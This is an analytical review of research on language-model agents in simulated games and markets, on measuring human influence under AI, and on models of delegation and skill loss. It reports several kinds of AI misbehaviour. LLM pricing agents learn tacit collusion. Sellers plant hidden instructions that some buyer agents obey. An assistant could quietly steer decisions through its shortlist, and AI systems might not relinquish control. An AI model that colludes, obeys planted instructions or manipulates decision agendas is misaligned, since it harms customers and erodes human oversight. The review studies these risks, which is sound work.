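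Vallinder and Hughes ran the game five times with each of three models, then five more times with a punishment option that let a donor spend x units to destroy 2x units of the recipient's wealth.

| Model | Wealth over ten generations | Effect of allowing punishment | Encounters with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose on average | Rose further | 0.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable rise | Fell substantially | 14.29% |
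| GPT-4o | Declined slightly in every run | Little change | 1.65% |

Claude's strategies became more elaborate over the generations. One first-generation agent opened with a donation of 40 percent, then based its donations on the average it had seen others give. A tenth-generation agent opened with 62 percent and used a weighted formula that penalized recipients who had given little. GPT-4o's opening donation instead fell from 20 percent to 6 percent.

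The three models played with identical payoffs and instructions, so the differences between them come from the models, including how each reacts to the same wording. The general pattern stayed the same when recipients got one and a half or three times what the donor gave up, instead of twice. Limiting what donors could see had a larger effect. When they saw only one link of the chain instead of three, cooperation among Claude agents increased less, and Gemini's occasional gains disappeared.

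Even with Claude, cooperation failed to develop in two of the five runs without punishment. First-generation agents gave 44 and 47 percent on average in those two runs, compared with 50, 53 and 54 percent in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation fails to develop when initial generosity is below a critical threshold. Five runs are too few to establish such a threshold, but it would be easy to test for one by setting the first generation's donations directly.

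It is also unclear how much of the rise in donations comes from inheriting successful strategies. In a successful Claude population, generous agents were somewhat more likely to survive, as the theory requires. But new Claude agents also tended to be more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents less so. If a model makes every strategy it reads more generous, donations will rise even if selection has no effect. Vallinder and Hughes propose testing this by placing new agents in a fixed population, but they did not run the test.

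The benefit of punishment for Claude is similarly hard to interpret. Its agents punished in 0.06 percent of encounters, which, given the number of games played, is only about four punishments across all five runs. Either the possibility of punishment kept agents generous, or the improvement was partly luck, since wealth varied greatly between runs. Gemini's result is more robust in one respect, because its agents punished often and each punishment reduces the wealth of both the punisher and the punished.

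Vallinder and Hughes left open what would happen if agents could talk and if populations contained different models. Experiments with the fishery partly answer both questions. They show that good behaviour can spread through conversation, but only if the resource survives long enough. Curvo and colleagues mixed DeepSeek-V3, which fishes sustainably, with GPT-4o-mini, which overfishes in the first month before anyone has spoken. A single GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek agents reduced its catch after the others proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and all these groups lasted the year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run in three lasted the year. With three, the lake collapsed after a month, before conversation could help. Four GPT-4 Turbo agents also persuaded a single GPT-4o-mini agent to fish less, but their lake still collapsed after about four months.

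Mathematical models of mixed human and AI populations give similar results. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which a small share of unconditional cooperators is enough to stabilise cooperation. The effect depends on how strongly people copy whoever is doing best. Where reputations are visible, agents that help only those in good standing can start large-scale cooperation. The agents in these models follow fixed rules, so it is still unknown whether language models would keep to their roles under pressure.

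### Sellers that learn not to compete

Vallinder and Hughes point out that cooperation between agents is not always desirable, for example when the agents of rival firms fix prices together. In a market simulation, sellers gain by competing less, and the customers who pay the higher prices usually appear only as a demand formula.

Suppose two firms each earn 10 a month at a high price. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 15 for one month, after which both charge the competitive price and earn 6. If a firm values each month's profit at a fraction δ of the previous month's, keeping the price high is worthwhile when

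10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. The high price needs no agreement between the firms. It is enough that each expects a price cut to start a price war.

Simple learning programs can discover this by themselves. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on preventing collusion between language models, cites Calvano and colleagues (2020) for the finding that independent pricing algorithms can settle above the competitive price without communicating. Their algorithms used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimated value Q for every price in every situation. Here the situation is the pair of prices both firms charged last time. After each round, the program updates one entry:

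new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how much weight the program gives to new experience. At first the program often tries random prices, and later it mostly picks the price with the highest value. Nothing in the program represents a competitor, an agreement or a law against cartels.

High prices could also arise if the programs had simply failed to learn to compete, so Calvano and his co-authors tested for collusion by forcing one trained program to cut its price. The other retaliated with a price cut, and over the following rounds both gradually returned to the high price. Profits also fell sharply when the programs gave little weight to the future, as the inequality above implies. The programs had therefore probably learned to reward and punish one another. This behaviour was profitable under the payoffs, and the programs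 were capable of it because they remembered past prices. *Institutional AI* adds that the stability of this behaviour depends on the timing of moves and on what sellers can observe.

Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach this point, which would be a serious obstacle in a real shop. Simpler repricing programs, however, are already common on Amazon's marketplace. Language models start with general knowledge about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave pricing agents the record of past prices and profits, let them write notes to themselves, and told them to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds.

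The most revealing control added a reminder to the prompt that undercutting a competitor usually sells more of the product. Agents given this reminder charged less than agents without it, but still more than the competitive price. Both versions of the prompt would look harmless to a manager or a regulator. Agents also wrote in their notes about concerns over price wars. So the incentive comes from the market's payoffs, the expectation of retaliation comes from the model, and the prompt affects how far prices rise. As with Rehm's voters, a single measure of a model's tendency to collude would mean little without the prompt used to obtain it.

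Firms can avoid competition by dividing a market as well as through their prices. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms chose how much of several goods to produce. Firms with lasting memory divided the market by specialising in different goods, again without communicating.

### Buyers with agents of their own

In all these markets the buyers were passive. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation environment from Microsoft, uses agents for both buyers and sellers. Its main experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent receives a request, searches for suitable businesses, asks questions, possibly negotiates, and pays for one of the offers. The customers and businesses are synthetic, so the researchers know what each purchase is worth to each customer and can calculate the customers' total gain.

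The best models came close to the highest possible gain only when the search function returned the right businesses, and they did considerably worse with realistic search. Since the agents were the same in both cases, part of the loss can be attributed to the search function. Another part came from the agents. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. Sellers in such a market would have much more reason to invest in speed than to improve their product.

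Some sellers also tried to manipulate the buyers' agents with false credentials, invented popularity, or messages containing hidden instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attempts, while several other models, including GPT-4o, paid the manipulative seller when it used hidden instructions. Every model faced the same payoffs and messages, so the difference comes from the models. The preference for the first offer may be easier to fix by changing the market than by changing the agents. An operator could hold back all offers until a deadline and present them in random order, and the same simulation could test whether that works.

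A market operator might prefer to exploit such weaknesses. *Institutional AI* cites Affonso (2026) on what he calls vertical tacit collusion, in which a shopping platform and its sellers independently learn complementary strategies that exploit biases in customers' AI agents. Customers lose even though the platform and sellers have made no agreement, and a regulator who looked only for similar prices among competing sellers would probably miss this collusion.

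## Measuring human influence in a model

The simulated fisheries and markets contained few people or none, but "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors, is mainly about people losing influence. To simulate that loss, a modeller needs a numerical measure of human influence, and researchers have only begun to propose one.

### The argument as a causal chain

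Institutions serve people partly because laws and elections force them to, and partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a broadcaster needs an audience. This dependence gives people leverage even where they have no vote, because they can strike, emigrate or stop watching.

AI substitutes weaken that need. A firm that replaces its staff with AI saves money and loses a reason to care what the staff want. If AI companies pay most of the taxes, a government loses less by neglecting its citizens. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?* that as people become less central to a system, they become less able to align it with human values. This can happen even if no AI system is hostile and each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it.

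Changes in the economy, the state and culture then reinforce one another. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes some of the links. Economic power funds political campaigns and controls media platforms, regulation determines which industries stay profitable, and cultural narratives affect both what people buy and which policies are feasible. Voters who wanted to use the state to correct the economy might therefore find that the state had changed too.

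A simulation of this chain would need at least the following quantities. Only the first has a standard measure.

| Quantity | Possible data | Agreed measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of national income paid as wages | National accounts | Yes |
| Share of taxes that depends on people's work and spending | Tax records | Partly |
| Share of work done by AI | Company surveys, usage records | No |
| The state's need for human officials, soldiers and consent | Staffing figures, as a rough guide | No |
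| Share of culture that AI produces or selects | Samples of content, recommendation records | No |
| Human influence over decisions | Coalition counts, rates of overriding AI | No |
| How well institutions serve people | Surveys, income and health statistics | No |
| Ability to take decisions back from AI | Trial periods without AI | No |

The modeller would also have to connect these quantities. Some feedbacks speed the process up. For example, AI companies' profits pay for lobbying that loosens the rules on AI, and people who delegate a task lose practice at it and delegate more. Others, such as protests, strikes, boycotts and new laws, slow it down. Each feedback needs a strength and a delay, and researchers have estimated few of these.

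A model should record human influence and human welfare separately because one can fall while the other rises. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* warns that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. A model that tracked only human influence would count every such handover as a loss.

Sahoo expresses a version of the argument in equations. In his account, institutions attend to visible crises and neglect slow risks, and so lose the experts who could challenge an AI system's decisions. Meanwhile, the AI systems keep pursuing values that people set years earlier. Once human capacity falls below a critical threshold, rebuilding it costs more than institutions are willing to spend. In his simulations, this happens within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions.

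Those figures reflect the model's equations more than the real world, because there is no agreed scale of institutional capacity on which to place the threshold. The conclusion that safeguards delay the outcome but don't prevent it also depends on assuming that institutions won't pay to rebuild lost expertise.

### Counting who can settle a decision

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American policy research institute, propose a way to measure the sixth quantity in the table. They borrow from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

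Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics based on decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a collective decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose this power if any member left. The metrics are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

On a five-member board that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems take over seats one at a time, these coalitions change as follows.

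| AI members | Wholly human | Mixed | Wholly AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each step replaces one person with an AI member, but the first step removes six of the ten all-human majorities. With two AI members, the three remaining people can still pass anything they agree on. Once there are three AI members, the people need at least one AI vote to pass a proposal, and the AI members can pass one without any human votes if they all agree.

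Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation for important decisions. A law could require at least one wholly human winning coalition, or only forbid wholly AI ones. On this board, either law would allow two AI members. But if decisions needed four votes out of five, the first law would allow one AI member and the second would allow three.

Moon and Boudreaux think people could lose agency in three ways. The table illustrates one of them, AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems become members of the deciding group. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. For example, if the board shrinks from five people to three, it has only three minimal coalitions, with two members each. This changes the size and distribution metrics but not the composition metric, because all the minimal coalitions are still human. In agenda control, AI systems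 shape which options reach the people who decide.

The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux want to monitor how far a society is from this point. Taken literally, the condition does not distinguish human control from its loss. A board of five people that must decide unanimously has only one minimal coalition, all five members, so it meets the condition even though no AI system has any say. A board of five AI systems that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, so it does not meet the condition even though people have lost all influence. To tell whether people have lost control, one also has to know who belongs to the coalitions.

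Counting wholly human coalitions is also a poor way to compare institutions, because it would make large bodies look far more endangered than small ones. In an assembly of 100 members, ten of them AI systems, a majority needs 51 votes, and only about one minimal coalition in 2,100 is wholly human, even though the 90 people could easily outvote the AI systems. On the board of five, a single AI member holds a larger share of the seats but leaves four in ten minimal coalitions wholly human. The count can still show a trend within one institution.

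A count of coalitions also treats every combination of members as equally likely. Two AI members that run on the same language model might always vote alike, as the nine Claude Haiku agents did when they all chose the same server. If the three people on the board vote independently and at random, the AI pair gets its way in seven out of eight decisions, because it needs only one more vote for a majority. Each person gets their way in five out of eight.

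### Influence without a vote

AI systems can influence a board without having seats on it. Suppose all five members are human and must choose among options A, B and C. Two members rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. An AI assistant prepares a shortlist of two options for the vote.

A beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. The assistant can therefore get any of the three outcomes by choosing which option to leave out. All five people still vote freely, and all ten minimal coalitions still consist only of humans. In RAND's interview about the model, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control practically invisible, since people never learn about the options an AI system has excluded.

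A modeller can include the assistant by treating it as part of the procedure. No three people can secure an option that the assistant keeps off the shortlist, so each minimal coalition now consists of the assistant and three people. The number of minimal coalitions made up only of people drops from ten to zero. The metric can therefore capture agenda control only if the modeller already knows who writes the shortlist.

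Advice is harder to include. If each member independently follows an AI system's recommendation 80 percent of the time and votes against it otherwise, the board adopts the recommendation 94 percent of the time. That figure doesn't measure the AI system's influence, because the members might have voted the same way without its advice.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. A falling override rate could mean that people have stopped checking the advice or that the advice has improved. To find out which, auditors could record people's choices before showing them the advice, or insert a few deliberately bad recommendations and count how often people accept them. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making.

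A board can also depend on AI so heavily that its votes have little effect. Five people might agree to switch off the AI system that runs their payroll, then find that nobody knows how to pay the staff. The coalition count would not change when they lost that knowledge. Boudreaux lists this loss of expertise as one reason disempowerment could become irreversible. He adds that AI systems might not give up control, and that removing them from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. A simulation could represent the loss of expertise with equations for how delegation reduces skill.

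The metrics suit boards, courts and parliaments best, because these have members and voting rules. Moon and Boudreaux intend them for many kinds of decision processes, but it is less clear how to apply them to a market or a culture. In Kulveit's argument, much of the leverage comes from people who hold no seat, such as workers who can strike.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment in individual people's use of AI by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and a third, Douglas, co-wrote the original argument.

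Under one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. For example, someone who wants to save a forest might ask an AI assistant to write a public comment on a development plan. If the comment misstates their position and they send it anyway, their action no longer matches their values.

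A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A smaller Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. Of the 1.5 million conversations, roughly 1,100 (0.076 percent) had severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as when Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

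The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018 percent, and no cases of distorted value judgements. These rates are probably underestimates, because people don't always recognise the harm or return to the chat to report it.

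The ratings are approximate. Over 95 percent fell within one level of a human rating, but on a four-level scale this counts a severe case rated moderate as a success. Because the thing measured is so rare, even a small false-alarm rate can add a lot to the total.

Rates varied much more by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up around 40 percent of use. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why. Users also rated conversations with such potential more positively than average. If companies train models on these ratings, they may reinforce the behaviour, and a simulation could include this feedback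 loop.

The loss of human influence over institutions depends on how individual effects combine and whom they reach, so it can't be calculated by multiplying these rates by the number of users. If AI advice changes the votes of 1,000 people in a referendum, half in each direction, the result stays the same. If all 1,000 switch from one side to the other, the margin moves by 2,000 votes. A finance minister's false belief can also do more damage than the same belief in thousands of private chats.

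People can also lose influence without any distorted conversation. A programmer might get accurate, useful answers from Claude every day until the employer needs fewer programmers. The study would not flag those conversations, so its low rate for software is little evidence of whether AI is replacing labour there. Sharma and colleagues describe the disempowerment in Kulveit's scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the kind they measured.

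Before AI agents compete with people directly, teams of people and AI assistants will probably compete with people working alone. If these teams win because they are faster, but their work poorly reflects the values of the people in them, a growing share of important work could drift away from human values. To test this, researchers would need to compare the output of teams inside organisations, which they can't see in single chat transcripts.

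### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios lack the social mechanisms that would make them plausible. He finds only feedbacks that make matters worse in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and in a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In both, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He regards this as technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society adapts to it.

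Jedlička lists several mechanisms that could change events. People might organise against AI, and others might organise in response. Countries might adopt AI at different speeds. Some users might become attached to AI systems, while others react against pressure to use them. He also stresses that people respond to what they believe, as when customers ruin a healthy bank because they expect it to fail. The expectation of very advanced AI could therefore cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

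The criticism is fair when applied to forecasts, since a model that leaves out opposition can't show whether opposition would succeed. The best reply is that resistance needs leverage, and replacing people with AI removes it. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Soldiers who refuse orders can stop a government only if it has no substitute for them. A country or company that held back could also lose out to competitors. Some of Jedlička's own mechanisms, such as attachment to AI and lock-in to earlier choices, would help the process along.

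A small equation with invented numbers shows where the two sides differ. Let x be the share of influence that AI systems hold, r the speed at which they gain it, and p the strength of human resistance. Suppose that x changes each year by

x(1 − x)[r − p(1 − x)].

The factor 1 − x after p means that people can resist only with the influence they still have. If r is 0.1 and nobody resists, AI's share grows from 10 percent to 50 percent in 22 years. Resistance with a strength of 0.2 reverses the trend only if it begins before then. Doubling the strength to 0.4 raises the threshold to 75 percent, which AI's share takes 33 years to reach. If resistance does not weaken as AI gains influence, the bracket becomes r − p, and resistance stronger than r succeeds whenever it begins.

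*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for waiting on the grounds that the process is gradual, so people will understand it better once it has begun and can then respond more effectively, perhaps with the help of powerful AI. In the equation, waiting is safe if resistance does not weaken, or if people can tell how close they are to the threshold. The second condition requires measures of influence that don't yet exist. Historical data could help test the first, for example by showing whether strikes won smaller concessions after employers had automated part of the work.

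## Models of delegation and loss of human skill

People can take a task back from an AI system only if they still know how to do it. Several researchers have modelled how delegation (handing a task or decision to an AI system) erodes human skill, and how the loss of skill then leads to more delegation. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, worked out one such model in detail. (The first author is not the Park who built the simulated town.)

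### Two linked equations

Park and colleagues describe a person, or the average of a population, with two numbers between 0 and 1. Capability H is the person's unaided skill as a share of full competence. Delegation D is the share of tasks the person hands to AI. Their rates of change are

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄.

The first term of the first equation is learning, at rate α. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, so the term includes the factor 1 − D. They learn faster if they already know something, and more slowly as they approach mastery. The small constant ε, set to 0.01, lets a complete beginner start learning. The second term is forgetting, at rate β, and it grows with both skill and delegation.

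In the second equation, K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse, and γ sets how strongly they react. The last term is peer pressure. Its strength is δ, and D̄ is the average delegation of everyone else. The factor D(1 − D) keeps the share between 0 and 1. In the mean-field approximation, everyone is alike, so D̄ equals D.

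The baseline values are α = 0.05, β = 0.03 and γ = δ = 0.5. The simulation has 100 agents that start near H = 0.8 and D = 0.1. At each step, an agent delegates with probability D and otherwise practises, then adjusts D. The table follows one agent with K = 0.9 that happens to practise twice and then delegate. It leaves out the small random amounts that the program adds, and assumes that the other agents delegate as much as this one.

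| Step | Action | H afterwards | D afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| 1 | Practises | 0.808 | 0.109 |
| 2 | Practises | 0.816 | 0.118 |
| 3 | Delegates | 0.791 | 0.130 |

The first practice step adds 0.05 × 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.0081 to the agent's skill. The one delegated step lowers it by 0.0245, more than the two practice steps added. Delegation rises in every step because the AI is better than the agent and other agents delegate too. At a skill of 0.8, an agent forgets faster than it learns once it delegates about a quarter of its tasks.

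If D stays fixed, skill settles near

H = 1 − (β/α) × D/(1 − D).

With the baseline ratio β/α = 0.6, someone who delegates half of all tasks ends up with a skill of about 0.4, and someone who delegates 60 percent ends up with little more than 0.1. Above 62.5 percent, almost no skill remains. The first equation therefore has its own critical threshold, which depends only on how fast people forget relative to how fast they learn.

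### Where the skilled state disappears

When K is below 1, the two equations together have two stable outcomes: people either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no skill. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. Fully skilled people are better than the AI and have no reason to start delegating, so small disturbances die out. At K = 1 they lose this advantage, and the skilled state is no longer stable.

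In the simulation, most skill disappeared much earlier. Park and colleagues swept K from 0.50 to 0.99, with 50 replicates per value, and had the AI fail in 5 percent of steps. Final average skill stayed above 0.80 for K below 0.80, then fell to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. They place the steepest decline at about K = 0.85, where raising K by 0.01 lowered average skill by about 0.12. They named the effect after a result in ecology, in which a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

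Park and colleagues attribute the early collapse to noise. As K approaches 1, the boundary moves towards the skilled state. With the baseline values, it passes through H = 0.94 and D = 0.09 when K is 0.85, and through H = 0.98 and D = 0.03 when K is 0.95. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per step for H and 0.005 for D, so over many steps it can push a skilled agent across the boundary. Beyond the boundary, delegation and forgetting reinforce each other.

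Noise is probably only part of the explanation, because the agents' starting point also matters. With K at 0.85, an agent at H = 0.8 and D = 0.1 has less skill and delegates more than the boundary point above, so it moves to full dependence even without noise. In their supplement, Park and colleagues report a threshold near 0.85 for the noise-free equations too. They also describe a noise-free population that starts at H = 0.95 and D = 0.02 and stays near full skill for every K below 1.

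The threshold of 0.85 may therefore depend as much on the agents' initial skill and independence as on the quality of the AI. Running the noisy simulation from the more favourable start would show how much of the effect is due to noise. The threshold's exact position is also uncertain because the published equations omit scope, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, which the simulation sets to 0.7. Varying the other settings moved the threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92, but those tests used different baseline values from the main sweep.

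### Practice, failures and recovery

Park and colleagues tested two remedies at K = 0.9. In one, the AI fails at random and everybody has to work without it. In the other, a rule requires people to do a fixed share of tasks themselves.

| Share of steps or tasks | Skill with AI failures | Skill with mandatory practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.127 | 0.159 |
| 5% | 0.160 | |
| 10% | | 0.218 |
| 12% | 0.208 | |
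| 20% | 0.278 | 0.305 |
| 25% | 0.346 | |
| 30% | | 0.418 |
| 40% | | 0.528 |

The practice runs also included AI failures in 5 percent of steps, which is why the starting values differ. Both remedies work by giving people practice. A 20 percent practice rule plus the background failures leaves people doing about 24 percent of the work without AI, and produces nearly the same skill as failures in 25 percent of steps.

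Park and colleagues emphasise that requiring 20 percent practice preserves 92 percent more skill than having no rule. But agents under this rule still lose over 60 percent of their initial skill of 0.8. Only the 40 percent rule keeps them above 0.5, which Park and colleagues treat as the minimum for resilience. They also claim that AI failures are beneficial, but their model has no variable for the work itself, so a hospital outage, for example, would count only as training, regardless of the harm it caused.

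The formula for fixed delegation shows why small amounts of practice help little. If β/α is 0.6, people need to do at least 37.5 percent of tasks themselves to keep a substantial part of their skill. The school-test data discussed below imply a ratio of about 0.31, which would lower that minimum to 24 percent. Setting a sensible rule for a real profession would require measuring both rates in that profession.

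Park and colleagues also call the dependent state practically irreversible. They estimate that raising skill from zero to 0.5 would take about 2,000 time steps even without AI, and that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. But their own equation gives about 90 steps for the same rise from zero to 0.5, because skill grows by 0.0005 per step at first and then faster as it recovers. By comparison, full delegation takes about 76 steps to reduce skill from 0.5 to 0.05.

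People stay in the dependent state mainly because of the second equation. As long as a capable AI is available, people with little skill prefer to delegate and never get the practice they need. If they lost access to it, they would relearn about as fast as they forgot. Real recovery could be slower, because the model assumes that learners don't need teachers, and the last teachers may have retired.

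Park and colleagues used a two-skill version of the model to test whether people could make up for lost skill by learning something else in the time they save. Moving all the freed time to the other skill raised total skill modestly when AI was good at only one of them, but people lost both skills when AI was good at both. The second result rules out making up the loss this way only if AI eventually covers everything worth learning, and if working with AI teaches no useful skills of its own.

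### Four calibrations with one data point each

To estimate how fast people forget, Park and colleagues used four published studies.

| Skill | Reported loss | Period | Forgetting rate β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams after studying with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Detecting growths in the bowel | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Spatial memory of GPS users | About 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
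| Situational awareness of pilots | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

For each study, Park and colleagues calculated β = −ln(1 − loss)/time. This formula gives a value of β for any loss, so the fit could not have failed, as they acknowledge. A single measurement also can't show whether a decline was exponential, linear or sudden. The procedure fixes the learning rate at 1 instead of the 0.05 used in the simulation, so it doesn't estimate the ratio β/α, on which the results depend.

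Some of the figures for skill loss are doubtful. The figure for pilots is the share who failed a test, which need not equal the average loss of skill. The figure for GPS users comes from a correlation, which doesn't show how large the decline was. The students who used GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower than other students, but they weren't compared with their own earlier scores, so they may have learned less rather than forgotten what they knew.

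The studies support the idea that practice matters. Students who got hints from GPT-4 but no answers showed no loss, and pilots kept the manual skills they still used but lost some of the mental skills that automation had taken over. Park and colleagues concede that this evidence supports only the rates of decay and that the threshold remains a hypothesis.

### Twenty years of school tests

Park and colleagues' main empirical test uses scores from PISA, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives to 15-year-olds about every three years. They fitted the first equation to 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They used each country's rate of internet adoption as D, and compared the result with two simpler models.

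| Model | Parameters | R² | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill equation | 3 | 0.946 | 521 |
| Exponential decline | 16 | 0.961 | 547 |
| Separate straight line for each country | 30 | 0.981 | 541 |

R² is the share of the variation in scores that a model reproduces. The skill equation has the lowest R² but the best Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure that penalises each additional parameter and is better when lower. With 102 data points, each parameter adds about 4.6 points to the BIC. The exponential model's 13 extra parameters add 60 points, and its better fit lowers the BIC by only 33.

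This ranking depends on what counts as a parameter. An equation for how scores change needs a starting score for each country, and Indonesia starts far below Sweden. Fifteen of the exponential model's 16 parameters are starting scores. Park and colleagues don't report where their own equation gets its starting scores. If they took them from the data, counting them as parameters would raise the equation's BIC to about 590, and both other models would rank above it. The high R² is also less impressive because the countries differ far more from one another than most of them changed over the two decades.

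Even a perfect fit would be very weak evidence about AI, because chatbots became available to the public only in late 2022, according to the OECD report quoted in *AI helps students with work, but more use doesn't mean better scores* (Singh, 2026). Internet adoption is also a poor measure of delegation, since students with a connection may still do all their own mathematics. Any other influence that spread first in richer countries could fit similarly well. The OECD average fell by 28 points between 2003 and 2022, and 17 of those points were lost after 2018, a period that included the pandemic. Park and colleagues accept that their fit does not establish a cause.

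The fit also doesn't test the threshold, because it uses neither K nor the second equation. Elsewhere, Park and colleagues note that the same decline is smaller than their model predicts. They treat this as support for the model too, arguing that older tools such as calculators should do little harm. Because they count both a match and a mismatch as support, the comparison doesn't test the model.

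In 2025, when many students used chatbots, the OECD's average PISA score in mathematics fell to 463, as The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows* reports. That is about nine points below 2022, according to Qazinform's *PISA 2025*. If the fitted forgetting rate of 0.004 is per year, then under the equation scores would fall by less than six points in three years, even if students delegated everything. Chatbots may erode skill faster than earlier technology did, or the model may leave out whatever has driven scores down since 2018.

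Scores for individual students offer some support for the idea behind the model, because students who used AI to replace their work had lower scores, while those who used it to support their work mostly did not. Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* gives science scores that the OECD adjusted for home background. Students who never used a chatbot to draft assignments scored 509, while those who did so almost every day scored 481. Students who used one once or twice a week "to help me learn" scored 501, compared with 499 for those who never did.

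Forgetting cannot explain the whole pattern, though, because for every type of use, students who used a chatbot once or twice a year scored lower than those who used one weekly. Weaker students may also be more likely to hand over their work, and Qazinform notes that these associations don't show that chatbots caused the differences. But Hannon's *AI Use Contributes to Global Decline in Student Reading Skills, OECD Says* quotes Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, as saying that technology erodes the abilities it is meant to build. Hannon also describes a study of 26,811 students in central China, in which AI use raised homework grades but performance in closed-book exams fell sharply. This study is closer to what the model assumes because it compares work done with and without help.

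### Turning benchmark scores into K

Park and colleagues assessed whether today's AI is above the threshold by comparing language models with human experts on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. They divided each model's scores by the experts' scores, capped each ratio at 1 and took the average. The average was 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, which would mean that AI reached the critical region in March 2023.

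An average of exam scores is not a sound measure of K. In the equations, K determines whether people prefer the AI's work to their own. Exam scores are only a small part of that decision, which also depends on cost, trust and legal responsibility. The average also doesn't show scope, which Park and colleagues use to explain why calculators are harmless despite a K of nearly 1. The result is fragile too, because a less favourable estimate of GPT-4's bar exam performance reduces its average to 0.83, below the threshold.

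Park and colleagues cite GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, as evidence that capability drives delegation, because the share of its suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 30 to 34 percent over six months. That rise could reflect habit as easily as quality. A better test would give people the same task with AI systems of different quality and record how much they delegate. The simulation's time steps also have no fixed length, so even with a correct value of K, researchers could not predict when a collapse should occur.

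### Adding habit and retraining

In Park and colleagues' model, people delegate because the AI is better or because others do. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) adds habit, so that using AI makes an agent more likely to use it again. The simulation, built in NetLogo, has 1,000 agents with six skills each. Agents learn about 50 times faster when they work alone than when they use AI. In runs where agents were set to rely on AI half the time, they ended up using it for 76 to 84 percent of tasks.

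The most useful result of this model is that an employer who saw only people's work with AI would hardly notice their loss of skill. When Di Santi and Florida raised the rate of skill loss from zero to its highest value, the agents' retained skill fell from 1.00 to 0.33, but the quality of their work with AI fell only from 0.979 to 0.965. The researchers therefore recommend regularly testing people without AI. Drift, the change in unaided performance over time, was close to zero even for agents that delegated everything, probably because the researchers measured it at the end of the runs, when little skill was left to lose.

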